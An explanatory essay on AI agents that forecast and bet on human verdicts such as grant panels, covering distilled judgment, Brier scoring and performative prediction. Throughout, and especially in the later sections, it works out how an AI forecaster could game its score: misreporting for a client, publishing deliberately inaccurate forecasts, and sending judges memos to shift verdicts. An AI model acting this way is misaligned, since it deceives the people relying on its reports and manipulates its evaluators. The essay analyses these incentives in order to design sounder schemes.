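# Can AI agents be trusted to forecast and stake on human evaluations?

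## How betting on a human verdict works

Some forecasting systems are used to predict human evaluations, such as how a jury will score research projects, whether raters will find a fact-check helpful, or which of two chatbots users will prefer. A forecaster, who may be a person or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), predicts the result and gains or loses depending on how accurate the prediction is. The human evaluation that settles the forecast is the verdict, the person who gives it is the judge, and the money or standing at risk is the stake.

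Predicting human evaluations is attractive because it takes less expert time than carrying them all out. A foundation may receive 100 grant proposals but have only enough experts to read ten properly, while a model can read all 100 in minutes. Suppose several models predict the experts' score for every proposal, and the experts then evaluate a few that nobody could have identified in advance. The foundation learns which model predicted its experts best and uses that model's predictions for the rest. This design is called distilled human judgment, and the small human evaluation used to score the forecasts is a spot check. The predictions also reproduce the experts' faults, so if the experts favour famous applicants, the most accurate forecaster will favour those applicants to the same degree.

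### From futarchy to distilled judgment

The idea descends from economist Robin Hanson's *Futarchy*, which proposes a new form of government under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when a market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare. The market would compare bets on welfare if the policy passes with bets on welfare if it does not, and would cancel the bets whose condition isn't met. The remaining bets would settle on welfare as measured afterwards, so bettors would not have to predict anyone's opinion of the policy.

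Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, introduced futarchy to programmers on the Ethereum Foundation's blog (Ethereum Foundation, 2014). A year later, in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, Buterin (2015) turned to betting on opinions rather than measurements. He imagined a version of the discussion site Reddit on which every upvote or downvote is a bet. A comment's author must place the first bet, that the comment is good. In 99% of cases, the market only makes comments with high prices more prominent on the page. In the remaining 1%, a panel votes on the comment, and the bettors win or lose depending on how well they predicted the vote.

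Buterin (2018), in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, reduced the human share of the judging much further. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs itself through rules and votes on a blockchain.) In his scheme, a moderator called Doug has time to review fewer than 0.01% of posts. People bet at even odds on what Doug would decide, and software hides the posts with more money against them than for them. If Doug never reads a post, everyone who bet on it gets their money back.

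Buterin's November 2024 essay, *From prediction markets to info finance*, describes the general scheme, which he credits to Hanson. A community takes a judging process that it trusts but cannot afford to run often, opens a market on what the process would decide each time a question comes up, and runs the real process in perhaps one case in 10,000. Buterin expects the market to converge on the trusted process, because only those who predict it well make money. The word "distilled" comes from machine learning, where engineers train a smaller model to imitate a large one. The scheme is part of a wider programme, "info finance", in which a designer will "start from a fact that you want to know" (quoted from the essay in *Info Finance*, 2024) and build a market to reveal it.

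Hanson has applied the same idea to court cases and other disputes. His *Meta Jury Markets* would get quick, cheap rulings from markets that predict what a randomly convened, well-resourced jury would decide if it later heard the case. The legal scholar Abramowicz (2021) describes a related scheme for compensation claims in *Random Selection*. Citizens sell their claims on a government fund to intermediaries. The government values only a small random sample of the claims, then divides the fund among the intermediaries in proportion to those values.

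AI makes such schemes look affordable. A skilled human trader will not study a question for a few hundred dollars, so small markets tend to work badly. Buterin argues that with AI traders, one might get "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume". The Deep Funding rounds, which divide money among open-source software projects, have since used distilled judgment. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026) reports another such scheme, which Buterin proposed in February 2026 to reward people who make online content.

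### A hundred proposals, ten verdicts

A hypothetical foundation has 100 proposals and a panel that can score ten of them, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (outstanding). Two AI forecasters, A and B, each deposit $1,000 and submit a predicted score for all 100. After both have submitted, the foundation picks ten proposals at random and sends them to the panel, which has not seen the forecasts. For each of the ten, the foundation squares the difference between each forecast and the panel's score. The forecaster with the larger squared error on that proposal pays the other $100 times the difference between their squared errors.

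| Proposal | Panel's score | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's squared error | B's squared error | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | $8 to A |
| 17 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | $3 to A |
| 23 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.04 | $4 to A |
| 31 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | $3 to B |
| 48 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 | $12 to A |
| 52 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | $1 to B |
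| 66 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | none |
| 71 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | $12 to A |
| 85 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | $8 to A |
| 96 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | $5 to A |
| Total | | | | 0.24 | 0.72 | $48 to A |

A ends with $1,048 and B with $952. A's forecasts now replace the panel's verdicts on the other 90 proposals, although ten verdicts are little evidence to justify that. The average gap between the two forecasters is 0.048 per proposal, with a standard error of about 0.016, so A is very probably the better forecaster, but how much better is highly uncertain.

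Neither forecaster knows which ten of the 100 proposals will be drawn, so both have reason to work on all of them. On average, a one-in-ten chance of playing for $100 is worth as much as playing for $10 on every proposal. At Buterin's lower rate of one spot check in 10,000, each judged item has to pay 10,000 times as much as it would if every item were judged, to keep the average reward the same. A forecaster may also wait a very long time to find out whether it was any good.

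The average squared error is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts stated as probabilities. Lower is better. In its usual form the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, but the same sum works for a verdict anywhere in between. The reason for squaring is what it does to a forecaster's incentives. Suppose A thinks the panel equally likely to give a proposal 0.2 or 0.8. If A reports the number r, its expected squared error is

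0.09 + (r − 0.5)²

The 0.09 comes from A's uncertainty about the panel, and A cannot reduce it by changing r. The other term is zero only when r = 0.5, the score A expects on average, so A loses money on average by reporting anything higher or lower. B's forecasts don't change this, because A cannot affect B's errors. A formula that makes it best to report the score you expect is called a proper scoring rule. This property holds only if the report does not affect the verdict.

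### Prices and reputations

A market can collect forecasts without asking anyone to state a number. The foundation issues a token for each proposal that pays, in dollars, whatever score the panel gives, so a token on proposal 48 eventually pays 20 cents. Suppose it trades beforehand at 55 cents. A expects a score of 0.4, so it sells for an expected profit of 15 cents a token, which pushes the price down. Trading stops when nobody with money left to bet expects a profit, and the price at that point is the market's forecast of the verdict.

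The market needs a rule for tokens on proposals that the panel never judges. If those trades are cancelled and refunded, the price estimates the score the panel would give if it judged the proposal. If unjudged tokens pay nothing, the price also reflects the chance of being drawn. For example, a token with an expected score of 0.4 and a one in ten chance of a verdict trades near 4 cents, and a reader has to divide by 0.1 to recover the forecast. Buterin describes decision markets in this second form, with one bet on which option people will choose and others that pay out on a result only if they choose it. Under both rules, traders are forecasting the scores of proposals that reach the panel, and drawing those proposals at random makes them resemble the rest.

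Somebody must also take the other side of the bet. In the 2018 discussion of Doug, a reader asked why anyone would bet in favour of obvious spam. If nobody does, those who bet against it earn nothing. Buterin replied that spammers would, to keep their posts visible longer, and that their losses would pay the people betting against them. He conceded that the rate of successful manipulation could never settle at zero, because without manipulators there would be no reward for opposing them. His 2024 essay adds a small subsidy for a market maker, a program that always quotes a price.

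Agents can stake reputation instead of money, in the form of track record, rank or permissions. The foundation could weight each forecaster by the inverse of its Brier score, which in the example gives A three times the weight of B. If A then puts an unjudged proposal at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.4, the blended forecast is 0.7. B loses no money but has less influence over where the grants go, and an operator would notice this when choosing which agent to run next year.

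### How a verdict differs from rainfall

A bettor may be able to influence a human verdict, because the people who decide it read the news, talk to colleagues and answer their email. Betting on rain is safer because the bettor can't change the weather, and a second gauge nearby would reveal any tampering with the first. Human verdicts often can't be checked this way, because there is no independent fact to compare them with. A rater who calls a claim false can be wrong about it, but whether a proposal deserved 0.6 or 0.7 has no answer outside the panel.

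Hanson faces this difficulty in *Meta Jury Markets* when he asks how to tell a good jury from a bad one. His first measure is calibration, meaning that things a jury rates 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Among calibrated juries, he prefers the more confident. Checking calibration requires knowing the truth. When the truth isn't known, he suggests consistency, because juries whose rulings lie close together are plausibly more accurate and less biased. Consistency is a reasonable substitute as long as the juries reach their rulings separately. Two panels that have seen the same published forecast will also agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of the quality of either.

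Some questions expose bettors to a bad judge more than others. Hanson writes in *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* that very specific questions, such as the result of a particular experiment, protect bettors most from corrupt judging, and he gives "Is the universe infinite" as an example of the opposite extreme. In 2018, Buterin wanted Doug's markets only for posts that are unambiguously spam, scams or otherwise malicious. On anything more subjective, he wrote, the community should vote, because a market would measure what people think a moderator thinks instead of what they think themselves. The same problem could arise in grant-making, which is much more subjective than identifying spam.

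### Four routes from forecaster to verdict

A forecaster can affect a verdict by publishing the forecast, supplying information or suggested answers, serving as a judge or recruiting judges, and influencing which items the judges see.

Publishing a forecast can influence judges through anchoring, the tendency to give a number close to one already seen. A judge who has seen a forecast of 0.7 may drift towards 0.7 without noticing. This could happen in Buterin's 2015 design, where highly priced comments get a better place on the page and the panel could include every member of the community. Many panellists would therefore see the market's estimate of a comment before judging it. A developer who replied to the 2018 proposal had built a market that hides the running vote to prevent herding. But secrecy removes the quick public signal that was half the reason for having a market.

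A forecaster may also influence the verdict through what the judges read, by writing a summary of a proposal, finding evidence about the applicants, or offering the panel a draft score to edit. *Meta Jury Markets* lists both resources for deliberation and independence from bribes by interested parties among the things that make rulings accurate. A well-researched memo from a forecaster with money on the result is a resource for deliberation, but it also comes from an interested party. It may move the panel towards a better verdict, a worse one, or the one the forecaster predicted.

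The most direct way to rig a bet on a verdict is to be the judge. Buterin saw that Doug could bet on his own decisions before announcing them, and proposed replacing him with a DAO, reasoning that a large body voting in the open cannot easily coordinate to cheat the bettors. In 2015 he had likewise said that his panel should be too large to collude in practice. Size guards against a conspiracy among existing judges, but it does less to stop a forecaster from recruiting new ones or entering many accounts under false names. Buterin therefore said the panel should be opened to everyone only if it had an effective defence against fake accounts.

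The selection of items for judging is easier to overlook. In 2015, 2018 and 2024, Buterin offered a variant in which items that attract more betting are more likely to be judged. This directs the judges' limited attention to the items with the most money at stake, but it also lets bettors influence which of their forecasts are checked. For example, a forecaster might understand 20 software proposals well, with a typical squared error of 0.01, and guess at the other 80 items, with an error of 0.09. Its true average error is 0.074. If it is the main bettor and bets five times as much on each software proposal as on each of the others, more than half of the judged items will be software proposals, and its measured average error will fall below 0.05 even though its forecasts are no better.

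The selection of cases that get a verdict can mislead a market even when no forecaster intends it. A commenter on *Meta Jury Markets* gave the example of plea bargains. Suppose 99% of defendants want to avoid prison, while 1% insist on a trial for the publicity and are rightly convicted every time. The market ends up predicting certain conviction. The 99% see that prediction and take a plea, so only the 1% go to trial. Their convictions match the prediction, and nobody finds out how a jury would have treated the rest.

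### Three meanings of trust

Trust in a forecaster depends on whether its forecasts match the verdicts, whether it reports what it believes, and whether it avoids interfering with the judges. A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hanson's chapter on foul play in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* also has separate headings for lying, manipulation and sabotage.

The spot check measures accuracy, and an honest forecaster can still be inaccurate. Dishonesty is harder to detect. Suppose A has a client among the 100 applicants and reports a score 0.2 above what it expects. If the panel draws that proposal, the lie adds 0.04 to A's expected squared error and costs A $4. The chance of a draw is one in ten, so the average cost is 40 cents. The other nine times in ten, A's inflated score is used in place of the panel's and may win the client a grant. The expected penalty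 is far too small to deter a forecaster with an interest of that size, and ten spot checks would probably not reveal the lie.

A forecaster can be honest and look accurate while still interfering with the judges. The panel scored proposal 31 at 0.9, and A had sincerely forecast 0.7. If A sends the panel a critical memo on the proposal after the draw and the panel settles on 0.7 instead, A's squared error there drops from 0.04 to zero, while B, at 0.8, is still off by 0.1. A collects $52 instead of $48, and its Brier score improves from 0.024 to 0.020, even though its forecasts for the 90 proposals the panel will never read are no better than before.

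## What scoring rules reward when the forecast changes the verdict

Publishing a forecast may be enough to influence the judges, even if the forecaster never sends them a memo. If the foundation had posted the forecasts on its website before the panel scored its ten proposals, A would have had to consider how each number would affect the panel as well as how accurate it would be. Computer scientists call a forecast that changes the probability of the thing it predicts a performative forecast. Publication alone therefore breaks the guarantee behind proper scoring rules.

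### Forecasts that survive publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known version of this problem the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a service that predicts light traffic on a road and so attracts drivers who fill it.

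Two papers in 1954 examined whether a public forecast could allow for people's reaction to it and still come true. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser. A forecast that still comes true after people react to it is a fixed point. One always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

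For a yes-or-no verdict, the argument can be drawn as a graph, with the published chance of approval on the horizontal axis and the chance that results from publishing it on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two chances are equal. The reaction curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, since no chance is below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, since no chance is above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once, so at least one forecast comes true when published.

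The argument fails if the judge approves every proposal with a published chance of approval below 0.5 and rejects all the others. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 0.5 guarantees approval and any other guarantees rejection. The best report under the Brier score is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

Researchers disagree about how often real reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) treats the 1954 papers as replies to Merton that showed only that accurate public forecasts were possible, and cites critics who think the continuity condition rarely fits social life. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grant-making has obvious jumps, such as the one at 0.5 when a foundation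 gives a full hearing only to proposals forecast above that level. A large panel whose members each have a different private cutoff would probably react more smoothly than a single judge.

A forecaster can also get around a jump by randomising. Against the contrarian judge, it could publish 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The judge would then approve half the proposals, which almost exactly matches the average forecast. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learning algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts this way by publishing forecasts, observing outcomes and adjusting, however abruptly people react. This takes many verdicts. For one test of calibration at 95% confidence, the sampling term in Perdomo's error bound falls below 0.1 only after about 4,800 verdicts. That is a worst-case figure, but it is far larger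 than a spot check of ten verdicts.

Calibration of this kind can also be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one point below any higher forecast. Mixing forecasts of 0.5 and just above it achieves calibration, but the event then happens about half the time and the Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecasting policy can get in this example. Publishing 0 every time would be slightly inaccurate, because the event would happen 1% of the time, but the score would be 0.01.

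### A false forecast with a better score

An example with a smooth reaction shows why a forecaster might avoid a fixed point even when one exists. Suppose that when the published forecast is p, the panel approves the proposal with probability

q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of p, the panel approves with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The chance of approval is 20% after a forecast of 0 and 70% after a forecast of 1. The forecast equals the probability of approval only at the fixed point, p = 0.4.

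The Brier loss is (1 − p)² if the panel approves and p² if it does not. The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p²

Putting in 0.2 + 0.5p for q gives

0.2 + 0.5p − 0.4p − p² + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The squared terms cancel, so the expected loss rises linearly with p and the best report is 0. The forecaster therefore reports that approval is impossible, even though the panel approves one in five of the proposals that receive this forecast.

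Like the expected squared error in the earlier scoring example, this loss is the sum of an inaccuracy term, (p − q)², and an uncertainty term, q(1 − q).

| Published forecast | Chance of approval | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
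| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

This time the forecast changes the uncertainty as well. Moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0 adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of uncertainty, so the expected loss falls by 0.04. A forecaster that pays $100 times its expected loss therefore saves $4 per proposal by deliberately publishing an inaccurate forecast.

When the chance of approval moves half a point for each point of forecast, the forecast has a strong influence on judges. The distortion shrinks quickly when judges react less. The next table varies this rate, called the slope, and keeps the fixed point at 0.4.

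| Slope | Best report | Resulting chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.388 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At a slope of 0.1, the forecaster shifts its report by about one percentage point, which few users would notice. At a slope above 0.5, the report that scores best is always 0 or 1.

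Scores on a scale can behave differently, because their average can change without changing how unpredictable they are. Suppose the panel is equally likely to score the earlier proposal 0.2 or 0.8, and anchoring pulls its score 30% of the way towards any forecast it has seen. The forecaster still does best by honestly reporting 0.5, since the pull narrows the spread of scores by the same amount whatever number the panel sees. But the measured accuracy becomes misleading. The possible scores are now 0.29 and 0.71, so the expected squared error falls by about half, from 0.09 to about 0.044, even though the forecaster knows nothing more about the panel.

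### Two correct forecasts of opposite verdicts

Suppose instead that the panel approves a proposal exactly when the published forecast of its approval is at least 0.5. A forecast of 1 then leads to approval and a forecast of 0 to rejection, so both are fixed points with a Brier loss of zero. The forecaster can choose the verdict and still score perfectly, so even a tiny side interest in the applicant would determine which verdict it chooses.

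*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a 2023 conference paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, gives a less extreme case. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. At three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, the probability of a run after readers react equals the forecast. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would be equally correct, each with an expected Brier loss of 0.09, but the depositors would much prefer the newspaper to print 10%.

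The foundation can't tell which kind of panel it has from accurate forecasts alone, however many there are. It would have to withhold the forecasts from the judges on some randomly chosen proposals and compare those verdicts with the verdicts on the rest.

### How general the failure is

The straight-line example is a special case of a model in Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022). In what Chan calls drift, publishing a forecast moves an event's original probability a fixed fraction α of the way towards the forecast. An original probability of 0.4 and an α of 0.5 give the line 0.2 + 0.5p. Chan also models reversion, in which a very confident forecast pulls the probability back towards one half. For example, supporters of a candidate whose victory looks certain may stay at home on election day.

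Chan then adds an audit. An expert who misreports may get caught and fined, and the probability of getting caught rises with the distance between the report and the original probability. The audit helps, but some report near the truth still does better than the truth unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. This holds under both reactions and for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where the truth is the only best report when forecasts have no influence). Under drift, it happens because a small lie lowers the expert's expected payoff, through lost accuracy and expected fines, by an amount proportional to the square of the lie's size. The gain from shifting the event is proportional to the size itself, so it exceeds the loss when the lie is small enough.

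For the Brier score under drift, Chan solves for the best report exactly. Write m for the original probability, and let the expected fine be k/2 times the squared misreport. As long as k is greater than 4α − 2, the best report is

m + α(2m − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula goes outside that range. In the running example this is 0.4 − 0.1/k. With k at 1 the expert reports 0.3, with k at 10 it reports 0.39, and with k at 0.25 or less it reports 0, as if there were no audit.

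Oesterheld and colleagues allow any reaction and any finite number of outcomes. The forecaster knows how people will react, but the person paying for the forecast does not. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a mild reaction for which that is the only fixed point, yet a different report scores better. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, a best report strictly between the extremes has zero probability of being a fixed point. In the yes-or-no case, such a report can be a fixed point only where the reaction has zero slope or where the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either verdict. Under the Brier score, the second condition holds only at 0.5.

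The same paper sets a limit on the distortion. For yes-or-no verdicts under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction. In the running example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. The researchers also generated random linear reactions for events with five possible outcomes and found the best report in 948 cases. The distance between that report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. Errors of that size would matter to a foundation, but nobody knows whether panels react like these random examples.

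### Changing the payment

For yes-or-no verdicts, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any limit on the slope of the reaction, using a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast. If the foundation tunes such a rule to keep the gap within 0.05 when the slope is at most 0.5, the best report in the running example is 0.5, which produces a 45% chance of approval. The forecaster now overestimates the chance of approval, because this rule gives higher scores when approval is likely.

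The difficulty is that the tuned rule penalizes a small misreport about 3,000 times as heavily near 0.9 as near 0.1. Tightening the permitted gap from 0.05 to 0.01 raises that ratio above 10¹⁷. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, even if forecasts stay well away from 0 and 1. They point out that nobody can sensibly pay an expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one half. An AI model trained on such a rule might also learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

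Even this repair fails with three or more outcomes. Under any scoring rule, some reactions to the forecast leave an error that the designer cannot remove. When reactions are weak, this error is proportional to their strength. The guarantee therefore does not cover a panel that can approve, reject or ask for revisions. The foundation could ask only whether the panel will approve, but it would then learn nothing about the other two verdicts. It would also need a reliable upper limit on how strongly its judges react, which means experimenting on them first.

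Chan suggests replacing accuracy payments with a flat fee and fining the forecaster if an audit finds that it misreported. Because the forecaster then gains nothing from the verdict, it does best by reporting the original probability. An auditor can impose this on a bank by demanding its internal documents, but the auditor has to know what the honest forecast would have been, and Chan concedes that fining an algorithm may not mean much. Under reversion, an honest forecast would also be wrong, because reporting an original probability of 0.8 lowers the chance to about 0.69.

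### Forecasts with conditions attached

Another approach is to ask the forecaster for a separate prediction under each condition that might follow from the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij take this approach in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a 2025 conference paper. In their example, a prediction of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a prediction of few leads to no distancing and many cases, so a single forecast is always wrong. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

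This works if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the condition is known. Boeken and colleagues prove that this requirement is necessary and sufficient to guarantee a correct forecast when the designer knows only which factors can affect which. If forecasts affect the verdict only through a visible decision, such as whether an applicant receives help with a draft, a jury system can meet the requirement by conditioning on that decision. If the judges read the forecast itself, the condition has to be the number they read. The forecaster would privately submit a list of predictions, such as a 30% chance of approval if the panel sees 0.2 and a 50% chance if it sees 0.6, and the foundation would choose what to display. The simplest condition is that the panel sees no forecast.

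Separation guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may not report it. Suppose a foundation has time to send one of two proposals to its panel and picks the one with the higher forecast. The panel would approve the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the foundation picks the first and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first and still reports 0.25 for the second, the foundation picks the second and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody can catch the false forecast because the panel never sees the first proposal.

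Boeken and colleagues show that, in worse cases, the forecaster misreports even the prediction that the verdict will test. Their impossibility theorem covers ordinary scoring rules, which compare one forecast with one outcome and distinguish between forecasts in a minimal way. No such rule makes correct forecasts optimal for every way a forecast might influence the condition, even if the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. They offer two ways around this result.

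One option is to pay the forecaster according to what the decision-maker values. If the foundation values an approval at 1 and a rejection at 0, and pays on that scale, the honest forecaster in the two-proposal case expects to earn 0.5 and the liar expects 0.25. This alone does not make the forecaster state exact probabilities, since any pair of forecasts that leads the foundation to choose the first proposal earns the same. The foundation can fix that by adding an accuracy payment smaller than the smallest possible difference in value between two choices. It has to know that difference in advance, and it must always follow the forecasts. Paying this way also gives the forecaster an open interest in approval, which would be dangerous if the forecaster could influence the panel in other ways.

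The other solution removes the reward for making verdicts predictable. Since the Brier loss is inaccuracy plus uncertainty, the foundation can estimate the uncertainty from several verdicts and subtract it. With two verdicts, the formula in Boeken and colleagues reduces to multiplying the two errors. Two judges see the same forecast and decide separately, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. In the running example, a forecast of 0 gives a product of 1 if both judges approve, which happens 4% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.04. A forecast of 0.4, the fixed point, has an expected loss of zero, so it is now the best report.

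This method needs at least two independent verdicts for every condition. Two judges who share tastes, or who talk before voting, provide less information than two independent judges. If two judges always agree, the product of their errors is the ordinary squared error, and the original incentive returns in full. A panel that deliberates and issues one joint decision cannot use the method on a single proposal.

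When the forecast decides only which item the judges see, a lottery can keep the forecaster honest with a single verdict. Boeken and colleagues prove that an older scheme by Chen and colleagues works if the foundation gives every condition some chance of occurring and divides each score by that chance. For example, the foundation could send the less promising of the two proposals to the panel 10% of the time and multiply the forecaster's score by ten when it does. Lying about the first proposal then lowers the forecaster's expected score by as much as it would if the panel judged both. The drawbacks are that the panel spends a tenth of its time on the less promising proposal and the forecaster's income varies more.

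### Training, markets and stable forecasts

Whether an AI forecaster responds to these incentives depends partly on how its developer trains it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can be good. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own predictions bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on that same data. In the running example, the optimal forecast is 0 and the stable forecast is 0.4.

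Repeated retraining tends to make the forecast stable. Suppose a developer starts with a forecast of 0.8, sees the panel approve 60% of such proposals, and changes the forecast to 0.6. The approval rate then falls to 50%, then to 45%, and each round halves the distance to 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the data do not react too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions is not met, retraining may not converge. With the contrarian judge, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With the panel that approves any proposal forecast at 0.5 or above, a model that starts at 0.6 settles on approval and one that starts at 0.4 settles on rejection.

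A developer who wants honest forecasts has good reason to prefer stability, even though Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecaster states probabilities and is scored by a strictly proper rule, a stable report is a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches, so it does not choose among them for its own benefit. The training procedure has to treat past verdicts as given and adjust only the forecast. Training an agent by trial and error to maximise its score over the verdicts that follow its forecasts would instead reward it for finding the optimum at 0.

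Markets can have a similar effect. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market. A trader who barely moves the price gains little by using it to steer the verdict. A jury market would need many traders who act separately, and a thousand copies of one AI model run by the same operator may not count as separate traders.

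### What the theorems leave out

The results provide little information about whether the verdict is good. If a panel would approve a weak proposal because of an optimistic forecast, that forecast can be a fixed point, and a repaired scoring rule will reward it. The results also don't establish how steeply people react to forecasts in practice, which has to be measured in experiments that show them forecasts. The slope of this reaction matters a great deal, since the best report in the running example falls from 0.388 to 0 as the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

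Most of these models assume a single forecaster who already knows how the judges will react. A forecaster without that knowledge would have to learn it by trial and error, and might never find the most profitable lie. Adding competitors changes the incentives again, because a forecaster paid relative to a rival also gains when the verdict lowers the rival's score.

Finally, the basic models assume that judges always react to the same forecast in the same way, but judges can learn. If a panel keeps seeing forecasts of 0 and approves a fifth of those proposals, it may start to ignore the forecasts. A forecaster that expects to publish for years would have to weigh that loss of influence against the $4 it saves on each proposal.

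## When a stake makes it pay to influence the judges

A forecaster can also change a verdict by means other than its forecast, such as sending the panel a memo, rewriting an applicant's draft or getting a friend appointed as a judge. Economists call this outcome manipulation, as distinct from price manipulation, in which a trader moves a market's price without affecting the event. Hiding the forecasts from the panel removes the effects of publishing them, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from sending a memo. Whether the memo is profitable depends on how much the forecaster has at stake and how cheaply it can change the verdict.

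### The break-even point

Take the tokens that pay, in dollars, whatever score the panel gives a proposal. A trader who holds n of them and raises the score by d earns n × d more. If raising the score costs c, including the expected penalty for getting caught, influence pays when

n × d > c

For someone holding 1,000 tokens, shifting the judges' evaluation by 0.05 is worth $50. A consultant would probably charge more than that for a persuasive memo, but an AI agent can write one for much less.

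The condition does not include the price of the tokens. Suppose the panel would give a proposal 0.40 if left alone, but the tokens cost 45 cents because other traders expect interference. A trader who buys 1,000 of them and leaves the panel alone loses $50. If the trader instead spends $10 on a memo that raises the score to 0.45, the loss is only $10. The trader therefore still has a reason to influence the panel, even though the higher price has removed the profit, and 45 cents turns out to be an accurate forecast of the manipulated verdict.

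Payments for accuracy create the same kind of position. In the example with 100 proposals, if A forecasts a, B forecasts b and the panel's score is v, A receives

100[(v − b)² − (v − a)²] = 200(a − b)v + 100(b² − a²)

Only the first term depends on the verdict, so A in effect holds 200(a − b) tokens. On proposal 31, A forecast 0.7 and B forecast 0.8, so A in effect held minus 20 tokens and gained if the score fell. Pushing the score down by 0.2 therefore earned A $4. Two forecasters who agree gain nothing by changing the verdict, and the incentive to influence it grows with their disagreement.

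### Before and after the draw

A spot check makes the gain uncertain. If the foundation judges each proposal with probability s and refunds the tokens on the rest, influencing the judges before the draw earns a trader s × n × d on average. With a probability of one in ten, the $50 gain falls to an average of $5. A trader who spends $20 on a memo before the draw would then lose money on average, but could still profit by waiting until the draw shows which proposals count.

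The foundation may also have raised the stakes to make up for the small chance of a verdict, so that forecasters still work hard on every item. If so, forecasters have as much reason to influence the judges before the draw as they would without one, and more reason afterwards for the items that are drawn.

| Chance of a verdict | Tokens held | Gain from a 0.05 shift, before the draw | Gain after the draw |
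|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $5 | $50 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | $50 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000,000 | $50 | $500,000 |

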